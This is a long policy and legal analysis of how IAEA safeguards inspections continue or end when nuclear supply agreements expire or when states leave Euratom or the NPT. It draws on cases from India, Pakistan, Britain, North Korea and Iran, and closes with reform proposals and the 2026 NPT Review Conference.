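India had always been open about how it read the expiry clause. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, written about six years before the agreement expired, reported India's contention that the reactors and all the plutonium in their spent fuel would then be free for use in bombs, and called this an "implausible and stubborn reading" of the clause. In 1993 a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission said that expiry "automatically lifts Tarapur from international safeguards" and left India free to reprocess fuel it owned. An American official answered that India had no legal ground for reprocessing even after expiry. Both statements come from another press report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted.

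A station of Tarapur's size would make roughly 75 kg of plutonium a year if it ran as steadily as the large reactor in the earlier example. At half that rate, it would still make about 900 kg in 24 years, or more than 110 significant quantities.

India had the stronger argument about inspections. Section 27 ended the IAEA's mandate when the supply agreement ended, Article X ended the supply agreement after thirty years, and neither text contained a survival clause. The United States had a right to demand its equipment and material back after an uncorrected breach, and a right to recover its fuel if the two sides failed to agree on bringing in the IAEA. The drafters included no right of return on expiry, which suggests that India could keep everything.

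The American case probably rested on Article VII, where India guaranteed the safeguards without mentioning a date, and on the requirement of a joint determination before reprocessing. The case makes some sense, because a peaceful-use guarantee that expired with the agreement would end when the stock of plutonium was largest and the supplier most needed protection. India had also received the reactors and fuel because it gave that guarantee, so the United States could argue that delivery had created a lasting legal situation. But the term in Article X applies to "this Agreement", which includes Article VII. The weapons guarantee also names only items transferred to India, so to reach the plutonium, the United States would have had to argue that making bomb material in a supplied reactor counts as using the reactor for weapons. That argument is reasonable, but it would justify a continuing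 promise of peaceful use more easily than a continuing right of inspection.

The IAEA agreed with India that its own mandate had ended. In a letter of 16 February 1994, printed in the IAEA's *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties* (1994), Director General Hans Blix wrote that the supply agreement had expired on 24 October 1993 and that the safeguards agreement had therefore expired the same day under Section 27. He did not address the American claims about the 1963 guarantee.

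Inspections continued because India had already offered to accept them. On 19 August 1993, its representative in Vienna wrote to the IAEA that India planned to run Tarapur for many more years and could fuel it with mixed oxide, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. India would soon start reprocessing the station's spent fuel to obtain the plutonium. In the same letter, India offered to keep the nuclear material under safeguards voluntarily, through an agreement with the IAEA alone.

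Two exchanges of letters kept the old terms in force between India and the IAEA until a new agreement was ready. On 4 October 1993, twenty days before the old agreement expired, the IAEA's board approved the first exchange, which ran until 31 December. On 2 December it approved the second, which ran until 1 March 1994. Inspectors therefore had a legal basis for their work throughout. But India could have refused either exchange, and nothing in the 1971 agreement would then have entitled the IAEA to continue inspections.

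Indian officials gave a political reason for the offer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Nuclear Chronology* (2011) quotes the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, R. Chidambaram, calling the interim arrangement a voluntary "confidence-building measure". In January 1994 he added that inspections would show the world India wanted the reprocessed plutonium only to run the power station. India also needed foreign fuel, or at least foreign tolerance of its plan to make mixed oxide fuel. India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo* quotes an analyst in New Delhi who saw American acceptance of that plan as a clear softening of the US position. If he was right, India gained the freedom to reuse its plutonium, and the United States got inspections that the texts could not have guaranteed.

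### The agreement of 1994

The new terms, set out in the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), took effect on 1 March 1994. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item it covers, or until India and the IAEA agree to end it. India could no longer leave on six months' notice, as it could have at any time since 1971.

The 1994 agreement also widened the promise of peaceful use by ruling out any nuclear explosive device. In 1971 India had agreed not to use the items to further "any military purpose". It described its 1974 explosion as peaceful, so it might have argued that a similar device made with Tarapur plutonium would not breach that wording.

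India obtained the position on the reactors themselves that it had recorded in 1963. The 1971 agreement listed both reactors as safeguarded items. The 1994 agreement covers all the nuclear material under the old agreement, along with later generations of plutonium, but it covers a facility only while that facility contains, uses or processes such material. This change has limited practical effect, because any new fuel that India loads into a reactor alongside safeguarded fuel also comes under the agreement. To free the reactors, India would have to remove all the safeguarded material and restart them with enriched uranium or plutonium from outside safeguards, and it had little such material to spare for a power station.

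India also kept the right to withdraw plutonium from the agreement if it first places an agreed equivalent quantity of other plutonium under safeguards. Before India moves safeguarded material to a new plant, the IAEA must have a chance to review the plant's design and confirm that it can apply safeguards there.

The 1994 agreement between India and the IAEA renewed the inspections but not the other controls that the United States had negotiated in 1963. The United States is not a party to the 1994 agreement, which contains no American right of return, no option to buy plutonium and no requirement for a joint determination before reprocessing.

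### Canada's exits from India and Pakistan

Canada stopped nuclear cooperation with India and Pakistan in the 1970s. What happened afterwards differed between reactors, even where the buyer was the same.

CIRUS was a research reactor near Mumbai that Canada supplied under a 1956 agreement, the year before the IAEA was founded. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but Canada did not obtain inspections. The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor on a similar promise. India then used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 nuclear test. India said it had kept its promise because the device was for peaceful uses such as excavation. Canada replied that nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012) puts "peaceful" in quotation marks.

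Canada suspended cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. This had little effect on the CIRUS reactor, because India could run it without Canadian help and there were no inspections for Canada to insist on. In January 1994, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, India was planning to close the reactor for a year to renovate it. India shut it down in 2010. The peaceful-use promise may have remained legally binding throughout, but Canada had no means of checking whether India kept it.

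Canada had also agreed in the 1960s to supply two power reactors in Rajasthan, and it had insisted on safeguards there. The IAEA took over the inspections under a 1971 trilateral agreement. When Canada left, India finished the second reactor alone. The IAEA kept inspecting the station because its mandate came from the safeguards agreement, which did not end when Canada stopped deliveries.

Canada's departure also gave India a new reason to accept inspections, because it left India dependent on another supplier that required them. The Rajasthan reactors needed more heavy water than India could yet make, so India bought some from the Soviet Union and in 1977 accepted a further IAEA safeguards agreement as a condition of the sale. In the 1981 debate in the Lok Sabha, a member said he had read that the United States wanted Tarapur to stay under safeguards on the Canadian model, since India had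 kept international controls on the Canadian-built reactors after Canada stopped supplying them.

The IAEA kept its right to inspect Pakistan's KANUPP power reactor after Canada, the supplier, ended cooperation, but inspections became harder. Canada had built the reactor near Karachi, and the IAEA inspected it under a trilateral agreement of 1969. Canada ended cooperation in 1976, after Pakistan declined to accept stricter conditions on its whole nuclear programme. Pakistan then learned to make its own fuel and had loaded some of it by 1980. Inspectors had been able to compare Canadian shipping records with what they found at the reactor, but they had no outside record of how many fuel bundles Pakistan made. In 1981 the IAEA reported that it could no longer give adequate assurance about the plant. The IAEA and Pakistan did not agree on additional surveillance until about 1983.

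The comparison between CIRUS and Rajasthan is unusually direct because both cases had the same supplier, buyer and cause of the break. It does not prove that inspections kept the Rajasthan plutonium out of weapons. India already had CIRUS, which was better suited to making weapons material, and later built a larger unsafeguarded research reactor beside it. Pakistan made its first weapons with uranium from an enrichment plant that no safeguards agreement covered. Item-specific agreements can give assurance only about the items they cover, so continued inspections at Rajasthan and KANUPP gave assurance only about those two stations and the material linked to them.

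### India's 2009 agreement and the "corrective measures"

India's next safeguards agreement was part of the bargain that reopened its nuclear trade with the United States and led to their 2008 supply agreement. In 2005 India undertook to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It hoped to be treated like the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and Ramachandran quotes the Indian foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, promising to accept conditions "no less and no more" than theirs. Those five states can generally withdraw plants and material from safeguards, but the United States wanted India's commitment to be permanent.

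The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) appears to give the United States what it wanted. It entered into force in May 2009 as INFCIRC/754, with the same duration clause as the 1994 agreement. Paragraph 9 makes continued safeguards on produced material mandatory, whereas INFCIRC/66 had described them only as desirable. Paragraph 29 requires the parties to take GOV/1621 into account when safeguards on an item end. Safeguards on a listed plant end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

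| | 1971 | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agreement ends | With the supply agreement, or on six months' notice from any party | When safeguards have ended on every item, or by mutual agreement | When safeguards have ended on every item, or by mutual agreement |
| Reactors | The two at Tarapur | Only while they hold safeguarded material | Those India lists, and others while they hold safeguarded items |
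| Promise of peaceful use | No military purpose | No military purpose and no nuclear explosive device | No military purpose and no nuclear explosive device |

The doubts come from the preamble, which describes reliable access to foreign fuel and support for an Indian fuel reserve as an "essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards. It adds that India "may take corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation" of its civilian reactors if foreign supplies fail, but the agreement does not define these measures. India had in mind its experience at Tarapur, where it accepted inspections in exchange for fuel and deliveries later stopped.

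Dean Rust, who had worked on the NPT and the IAEA at the US State Department, argued in *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards* (2008) that the wording of India's safeguards agreement could undermine its permanence. He was writing two weeks after the IAEA's board approved the text. American law required safeguards to continue even if the fuel supply stopped, for instance because India had tested a weapon, but India had tied its acceptance of safeguards to the fuel. Rust thought the negotiators had used ambiguous language to cover this conflict, and that each government avoided explaining its interpretation for fear of helping its critics. He thought India might use the text to demand that safeguards be removed from selected plants.

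IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei left the question open. He told the board that the agreement was of indefinite duration and that its termination provisions followed established IAEA principles. But according to Rust, he also called the preamble an integral part of the agreement and referred to *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. Rust took this as support for the view that India could insist on ending safeguards if its fuel supply failed.

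A change of circumstances seems a weak ground for leaving this agreement, though the wording gives the argument some support. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to invoke such a change only if the original circumstances were "an essential basis" of the parties' consent, and the Indian preamble uses the same phrase. But the parties must also not have foreseen the change, and they wrote the possibility of a fuel cut-off into the preamble. The change must also radically transform the obligations that remain. Losing foreign fuel would make the bargain worse for India, but admitting inspectors would be no more burdensome than before. International courts have rarely accepted the doctrine.

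India has more room to interpret the phrase "corrective measures" because nobody has defined it. But the measures' stated purpose is to keep the reactors running, which would not normally require expelling inspectors. India could buy fuel elsewhere, draw on a reserve, or load Indian uranium. It could also make mixed oxide fuel, as it planned to do at Tarapur in 1993. Indian uranium and its plutonium would come under safeguards once they entered a listed reactor. India might argue that this is unfair after a supplier has broken its word, but the operative paragraphs contain no right to withdraw a plant on that ground. A preamble helps to interpret those paragraphs but does not ordinarily override them.

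Paragraph 30 of the operative text still leaves one opening. It repeats the old INFCIRC/66 provision that safeguards on material end if the terms of the agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of this Agreement or otherwise". The duration clause should make expiration impossible without joint consent. "Or otherwise" is less clear, and a government that wanted to leave would probably combine it with the preamble. Paragraph 52 also requires India to report any disruption at a listed plant that results from a breach of its international supply arrangements, which would give India a formal way to put a fuel dispute on record at the IAEA.

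The dispute matters most for the eight Indian-built power reactors that had never been under safeguards before. An Indian reactor running on Indian uranium is under safeguards only because of the 2009 agreement (INFCIRC/754). For imported reactors and fuel, the supplier's own agreement usually requires safeguards too, as do older safeguards agreements such as the one for Tarapur. Paragraph 22 allows the parties to suspend these older agreements while the 2009 agreement is in force, so they should resume if it ever ends.

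India also controlled when the commitment began. The annex listing safeguarded plants was empty when the agreement entered into force, and India alone decides which plants to add. It had added all eight of the Indian-built reactors by the end of 2014. Since then, India does not appear to have invoked the "corrective measures" to remove any of them.

### Britain's planned exit from Euratom

Britain's departure from Euratom posed a similar legal problem without the hostility. Euratom inspectors did most of the safeguards work at British civilian plants. Euratom was also a party to Britain's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and Britain depended on Euratom's supply agreements for its nuclear trade with the United States, Canada and Australia. All of these arrangements would stop applying to Britain when it left.

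Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave Euratom and left on 31 January 2020, but a transition period kept Euratom's rules in force until the end of that year. By then the government had a replacement ready for each arrangement. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018, which made the national nuclear regulator responsible for a domestic inspection system. In June 2018 Britain signed a new safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol with the IAEA. It also signed supply agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada that year.

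In its withdrawal agreement with the European Union, Britain agreed to run a safeguards system as effective and as broad in coverage as Euratom's. It also agreed to meet Euratom's obligations to outside suppliers for nuclear items already on British territory, or to settle other terms with the supplier concerned. Australian uranium that had entered Britain under Euratom's promises therefore remained subject to conditions after Euratom's role ended.

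Britain was an easy case in some respects. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, and nobody feared that leaving Euratom was a step towards a bomb. Even so, the original timetable would have been tight. Britain first expected to leave in March 2019, and the regulator planned to meet only the IAEA's requirements by then and Euratom's more demanding standard later. The transition period gave the regulator until the end of 2020 to recruit and train the inspectors it needed.

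## What remains when a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

When a state's exit from the NPT takes effect, its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA ends the same day, and the state has no duty to arrange replacement inspections. Britain, by contrast, had replacement inspections ready when it left Euratom.

### The exit clause and paragraph 26

Under Article X of the NPT, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state which events it means. Article X does not give the Council power to approve or refuse the withdrawal.

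Paragraph 26 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, keeps an agreement and its inspections in force "as long as the State is party to the Treaty". This is logical because the agreement is meant to verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons, and a state that has left the NPT no longer owes that promise under the treaty.

The model has much stricter rules for removing individual items from inspection. While the agreement is in force, a state can have up to a kilogram of plutonium exempted on request, but inspections of a larger stock normally end only on narrow grounds, such as consumption or transfer abroad. A state may also withdraw material for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but only while that use lasts and only if it promises not to make weapons from the material. A state that wants to free ten kilograms of plutonium permanently must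 therefore satisfy the IAEA that one of the narrow grounds applies, but it can free its whole stock simply by leaving the treaty.

The NPT does not forbid its members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection. A state can build the plants, train the staff and accumulate the material as a member, then give notice of withdrawal and keep everything. Goldschmidt (2015), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, concludes in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole* that the state could then use all of this to make weapons without violating any treaty. This holds for plants and material that the state produced itself, but supplied items may carry separate promises to the supplier.

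The three months' notice gives other governments some time to respond, but a state's breakout time, the time it needs to obtain the prohibited capability once it decides to, can be shorter. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week. Inspectors keep their right of access during the notice period, so they should detect it if the state starts early. But a state that had finished its lawful preparations could wait out the three months and begin the next day.

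### Which inspections could continue

Some states had item-specific safeguards agreements with the IAEA before they joined the NPT. Paragraph 24 of the model for comprehensive agreements lets them suspend "the application of Agency safeguards" under these older agreements "while the Agreement is in force". When the comprehensive agreement ends, the suspension ends too, and the older agreement applies again. If the IAEA helped with a project, the state's promise not to use it for military purposes continues even during the suspension.

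A revived agreement covers only the items it lists, often a research reactor from the 1960s or 1970s. It may also have expired in the meantime, because paragraph 24 suspends the inspections without extending the agreement's term. Agreements that follow the GOV/1621 formula end only when the state has given up the items or nobody can use them any longer. Goldschmidt describes item-specific agreements in general this way, but the 1971 agreement for Tarapur expired with the fuel still in the pond.

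Obligations to suppliers also continue on their own terms. The table applies these rules to the main facilities in North Korea and Iran.

| Facility | Origin | What could still require inspections after an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea | Soviet Union | A 1977 item-specific agreement with the IAEA |
| Reactor that made plutonium for North Korea's weapons | Built by North Korea | Nothing |
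| Tehran research reactor, Iran | United States | A 1967 agreement with the IAEA, if its term has not run out |
| Bushehr power reactor, Iran | Russia | The terms of Russian supply |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, Iran | Built by Iran, with technology from a smuggling network | Nothing |

In both countries, the plants best suited to making bomb material are the ones over which no lawful supplier has any rights.

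### Do safeguards duties survive the exit?

Besides relying on his reading of Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, Joyner also argues from the customary law of state responsibility that safeguards obligations end when a state leaves the treaty. Under that law, a state is responsible only for breaching obligations that bound it at the time. Once paragraph 26 has ended the safeguards agreement, he argues, a state that turns inspectors away breaches no obligation.

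Some lawyers reply that the exit may never have taken effect, in which case paragraph 26 keeps the safeguards agreement in force. Joyner cites George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, two of the NPT's negotiators, who held that North Korea's reasons did not meet Article X's standard in either 1993 or 2003. North Korea had pointed to the continuing state of war and the American nuclear arsenal. Joyner also cites Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former ICJ president, who objected that neither was an extraordinary event because both existed before North Korea joined in 1985.

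The wording of Article X supports Joyner's view. A member may leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events exist, and its notice must list the events "it regards" as a threat. The word "extraordinary" must exclude some events, and Joyner accepts that a state has to decide in good faith, so an exit on an invented pretext would be unlawful. But the treaty does not name anyone to judge whether a state has met these conditions. The United States conceded in a 2007 working paper that the NPT gives no one the power to stop an exit on the ground that other governments find the reasons frivolous.

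American practice is consistent with this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, had almost the same exit clause as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Bush justified the withdrawal by citing a vastly changed world and new threats, without pointing to any particular event, and no government challenged its legality.

Joyner follows the international lawyer Masahiko Asada, who treats the notice rules as duties, not conditions of a valid exit, so a faulty notice would not by itself invalidate a withdrawal. Asada compares them with the UN Charter's requirement that a state acting in self-defence report to the Security Council. States usually fail to report, he says, and their action still counts as self-defence. The comparison is weaker for the length of the notice than for its contents. A state under attack cannot wait to defend itself, whereas the three-month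 notice period is meant to delay withdrawal, and a state that gave no notice could hardly claim to have left the same day.

Another dispute concerns what the state must do about breaches it committed as a member. Both sides agree that it remains responsible for them after it leaves, as NPT members have said and the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887. In general, a state that breaches an obligation must end the breach and make full reparation. If the state hid plutonium from inspectors, reparation could arguably include declaring the plutonium and letting inspectors account for it after the state leaves.

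Joyner doubts that this would achieve much, because it would be hard to say which states were injured and what would repair the injury. He also regards hiding material as a breach of the safeguards agreement but arguably not of the NPT itself. That distinction is narrow, because Article III of the NPT requires members to accept safeguards, so a state that persistently obstructs inspectors is arguably breaking both agreements.

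A 1990 arbitration between New Zealand and France gives Joyner better support. French agents had sunk the protest ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, and France had agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years. It let both leave early. The tribunal found France in breach but would not order the agents' return, because the three years had ended and a state cannot be ordered to stop breaching an obligation no longer in force. By analogy, a state that had blocked inspections before leaving the NPT would owe some remedy, but perhaps not the inspections.

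The European Union made the widest claim in a 2005 working paper that Goldschmidt quotes. It asked NPT members to affirm that everything a state develops for peaceful purposes as a member must stay in peaceful use, and under safeguards, after it leaves. This would cover plants that the state built alone. Article 70 gives the claim some support, because it preserves legal situations that the parties created by carrying out a treaty. But paragraph 26 deals directly with how long the inspections last, and a specific rule normally prevails over an inference from a general one. The claim makes more sense as a proposal for a new rule than as a description of the existing one.

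The Security Council can also create a duty that does not depend on the NPT. In Resolution 1874, adopted in 2009, it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty and to IAEA safeguards. Joyner believes that a similar order to Iran would exceed the Council's powers, partly because treaties are supposed to rest on consent. The opposing argument is that the Council could order a state to admit inspectors without forcing it back into the NPT, because the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions on threats to peace and gives that duty priority over their other treaties. For inspections alone, the opposing argument seems stronger, though any of the five permanent members could veto the order.

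### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. Inspectors soon found evidence that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites suspected of holding waste from that work. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

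After talks with the United States, North Korea announced on 11 June that it was suspending its withdrawal, a day before it was due to take effect. The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. North Korea then claimed a special status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, and decided for itself what inspectors could do. It left the IAEA in June 1994, but this did not affect its safeguards agreement, because paragraph 26 ties the agreement to membership of the NPT, not of the IAEA. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

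The arrangement collapsed at the end of 2002, when North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors, the last of whom left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Lawyers disagree about whether and when North Korea left:

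- If a state can suspend a notice and later resume it, North Korea left on 11 January 2003.
- If its 1993 announcement amounted to revoking the notice, three new months began in January 2003 and it left on 10 April. Asada prefers this date, and Joyner agrees with him.
- If its reasons or its notice were inadequate in a way that matters, it never left.

NPT members have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. The chairs of their meetings have kept its nameplate in their custody instead of opening a debate. The usual count of 191 parties, which AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) also gives, includes North Korea.

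Expelling the inspectors was a breach on any of these views, because they left before the earliest date on which North Korea's withdrawal could have taken effect. North Korea then took some 8,000 spent fuel rods that the IAEA had monitored since 1994, and later in 2003 it said it had reprocessed them. The rods contained around 25 kg of plutonium by outside estimates, or about three significant quantities. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

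The IAEA should have had a right to inspect the Soviet-supplied reactor whether or not North Korea had left the treaty. The comprehensive safeguards agreement covered the reactor if North Korea was still a member, and the 1977 agreement on that reactor should have applied again if it had left. But North Korea did not let inspectors in under either agreement. They returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 under a political deal among six governments to shut down the main plants, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

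This is a weak test of whether a government would respect a revived agreement. The Soviet-supplied reactor was small, and North Korea made its weapons plutonium in a larger reactor it had built itself and fuelled with its own uranium. Even full compliance with the 1977 agreement would have left that reactor uninspected.

The Security Council did little during the notice periods. In May 1993 it asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In February 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council, which adopted no resolution before 10 April. The Council first ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and follow the terms of its safeguards agreement after the 2006 nuclear test. Those terms have therefore bound North Korea under the UN Charter since 2006, whether or not it is still an NPT member. It has not complied, and the IAEA now monitors its programme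 mainly by satellite.

### Iran's access dispute

Iran has not left the NPT, so its comprehensive safeguards agreement still applies, but the IAEA has lost access to most of Iran's nuclear programme. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026, describes how this happened. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

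In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA stopped its work there a second time.

Inspectors now visit only the Bushehr power reactor. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were there. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports two visits to Bushehr in three months, compared with near-daily inspections in Iran before June 2025. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* describes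 Bushehr as the only facility inspected since June 2025, but this conflicts with the IAEA's account of autumn 2025.

The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. At 60 per cent, the smaller stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. The agency has not found that Iran diverted any of it, but says it cannot rule this out.

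Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where at Isfahan the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran cites the danger of further attacks to justify the lack of access for inspectors. In Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026), its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, claims that Iran has a legal right to suspend safeguards but has not yet used it. In the meantime, Iran would judge each inspection request separately. Young Journalists Club's *نمایندگی دائم ایران نزد سازمان ملل متحد در وین تأکید کرد* (2026) reports that Iran's mission also argues that the safeguards agreement has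 no provisions for wartime. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replies that a state cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

The model text supports Grossi because it gives the state no general right of suspension, and the absence of rules for wartime does not create one. Iran could invoke the Vienna Convention, which permits suspension when performance is temporarily impossible. That might excuse Iran from taking inspectors into a collapsed tunnel, but hardly from reporting where its uranium is.

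Iran has a better argument about confidentiality. It fears that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, will see what inspectors learn and use it to choose targets. The model agreement requires the agency to protect confidential information but allows it to give the board specific information about how a state is carrying out its safeguards. Iran's worry therefore has some basis in the text, but it is a better argument for handling the reports more tightly than for sending none.

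### What an Iranian exit would change

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. That month Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the body that sets parliament's agenda, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The Russian news outlet The Insider reported that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the treaty. In Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*, the chairman of parliament's national security committee says parliament could pass the law quickly once the leadership decides. A foreign ministry spokesman says in the same article that the leadership has made no such decision and that Iran respects its obligations while it remains a member. This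 was still Iran's public position in late November.

Leaving the treaty would at first change Iran's legal position more than it would change inspections. If Iran gave notice on 1 January 2027, its safeguards agreement would end around 1 April, and until then the IAEA would keep rights of access that it already cannot exercise. After that, the IAEA would have no agreement under which to demand access to the enrichment plants or the missing uranium. Inspections might continue at Bushehr, the one plant where they still take place, because Russia supplies the fuel and could insist on them.

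If Iran withdrew, its case would also test the argument that obligations already due survive withdrawal. The IAEA has demanded particular reports and visits, which Iran has withheld while still bound to provide them. A lawyer could plausibly argue that Iran would still have to provide them, including an account of the uranium. Iran could cite the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal and answer that it owed at most some other form of reparation.

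### Why the proposed reforms have stalled

Goldschmidt's remedy requires no change to the NPT or to existing safeguards agreements. A state would sign an additional item-specific agreement that it could not leave, starting with its enrichment plants and the plants that handle plutonium in bulk. This agreement would have no practical effect while the comprehensive one was in force, but would take over if that one ended. The state would do some extra paperwork but admit no extra inspectors.

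Goldschmidt wants exporters of enrichment or reprocessing plants to require that an item-specific safeguards agreement be in force before they ship anything. Since 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked its members to obtain assurances of "effective safeguards in perpetuity" before they export such plants. Officials told Goldschmidt that they intended to accept a buyer's promise to conclude an item-specific agreement if its comprehensive one ended. He considers it unrealistic to expect a government that has just expelled IAEA inspectors to negotiate new terms for them.

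Most enrichment and reprocessing plants are not imports of this kind, so Goldschmidt also relied on states setting an example. The five nuclear-weapon states would place the plants they already make available to the IAEA under such agreements. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands would follow, and then perhaps Brazil and Argentina. Iran would then be the only non-nuclear-weapon member with such plants outside these agreements, and he hoped to persuade it to join as a way of building confidence.

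Critics asked why a state that had left the NPT would respect another agreement. Goldschmidt answers that a state can lawfully leave the NPT but not an irreversible agreement. It would have to choose between openly breaching that agreement, which would probably bring sanctions, and building new plants, which takes years. That choice should matter to a government that wants to keep its trade and its legal position, but it would have mattered little to North Korea, which had already expelled inspectors in open breach.

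Critics also asked why a state with no intention of leaving should sign. Goldschmidt replies that nobody can guarantee what a future government will want. That is true, but it gives today's government little reason to act, and the states that could easily sign are also the ones whose exit worries other governments least. Goldschmidt conceded in 2015 that the idea had not yet gained much support.

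Under other proposals, NPT members would jointly decide to continue inspections after a state gives notice of withdrawal. Germany and France suggested versions in 2004, before the European Union's paper. In 2014 a group of states that included Germany and the Netherlands proposed that items acquired under the treaty's peaceful-use provisions remain under IAEA or fallback safeguards after a state withdraws. A statement that all members accepted would be evidence of what the NPT means, but it would not by itself change paragraph 26, because each state has its own safeguards agreement and must consent to any amendment to it.

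Some governments want a departing state to return or dismantle what it obtained from abroad. Joyner finds no general duty to do so, which leaves it to suppliers to require this in their contracts. Such a clause would not cover North Korea's main reactor or Iran's enrichment plants.

Some specialists want the Security Council to decide in advance that inspections must continue whenever a state in non-compliance gives notice of withdrawal. This would avoid a repeat of 2003, when the three-month notice period passed without a resolution. But the permanent members would have to give up their freedom to treat friends and adversaries differently. So far the Council has only promised, in Resolution 1887, to address any notice without delay.

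Many non-aligned states also object to all these ideas on political grounds. They regard the right to withdraw as part of the bargain they accepted, and they resist new limits on it while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Any one of them can block a change at the NPT review conferences, normally held every five years, because the conferences adopt their final documents by consensus.

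### The 2026 Review Conference

The most recent NPT review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and ended on 22 May without a final document, so it adopted nothing on withdrawal. The chair did not say who had blocked agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, while *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026) mentions differences over disarmament.

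Negotiators had already removed most of the draft's language on Iran and North Korea, the two countries that make withdrawal a practical problem. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the first draft mentioned Iran's non-compliance, but the final version said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, a statement bracketed to mark disagreement. That version also omitted earlier expressions of concern about North Korea's programme.

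Goodman argues that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. Avoiding that focus would be difficult when discussing withdrawal, because any new rule would immediately apply to Iran, which has a veto over the text. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The last final document they agreed on, from 2010, confirms that a state that withdraws remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but does not require inspections to continue after it leaves.

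## Do inspections outlast agreements that limit weapons?

Inspections under the treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons stopped on the same day as the limits or years earlier. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six governments did provide for some monitoring to continue for a decade or more after the first limits ended, but the deal collapsed before that could happen.

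| Agreement | Limits | Inspections or added monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1988 to August 2019 | 1988 to May 2001 |
| START | December 1994 to December 2009 | Ended with the limits |
| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 to February 2011 | None of its own; relied on START's until December 2009 |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | April 2011 to March 2020 |
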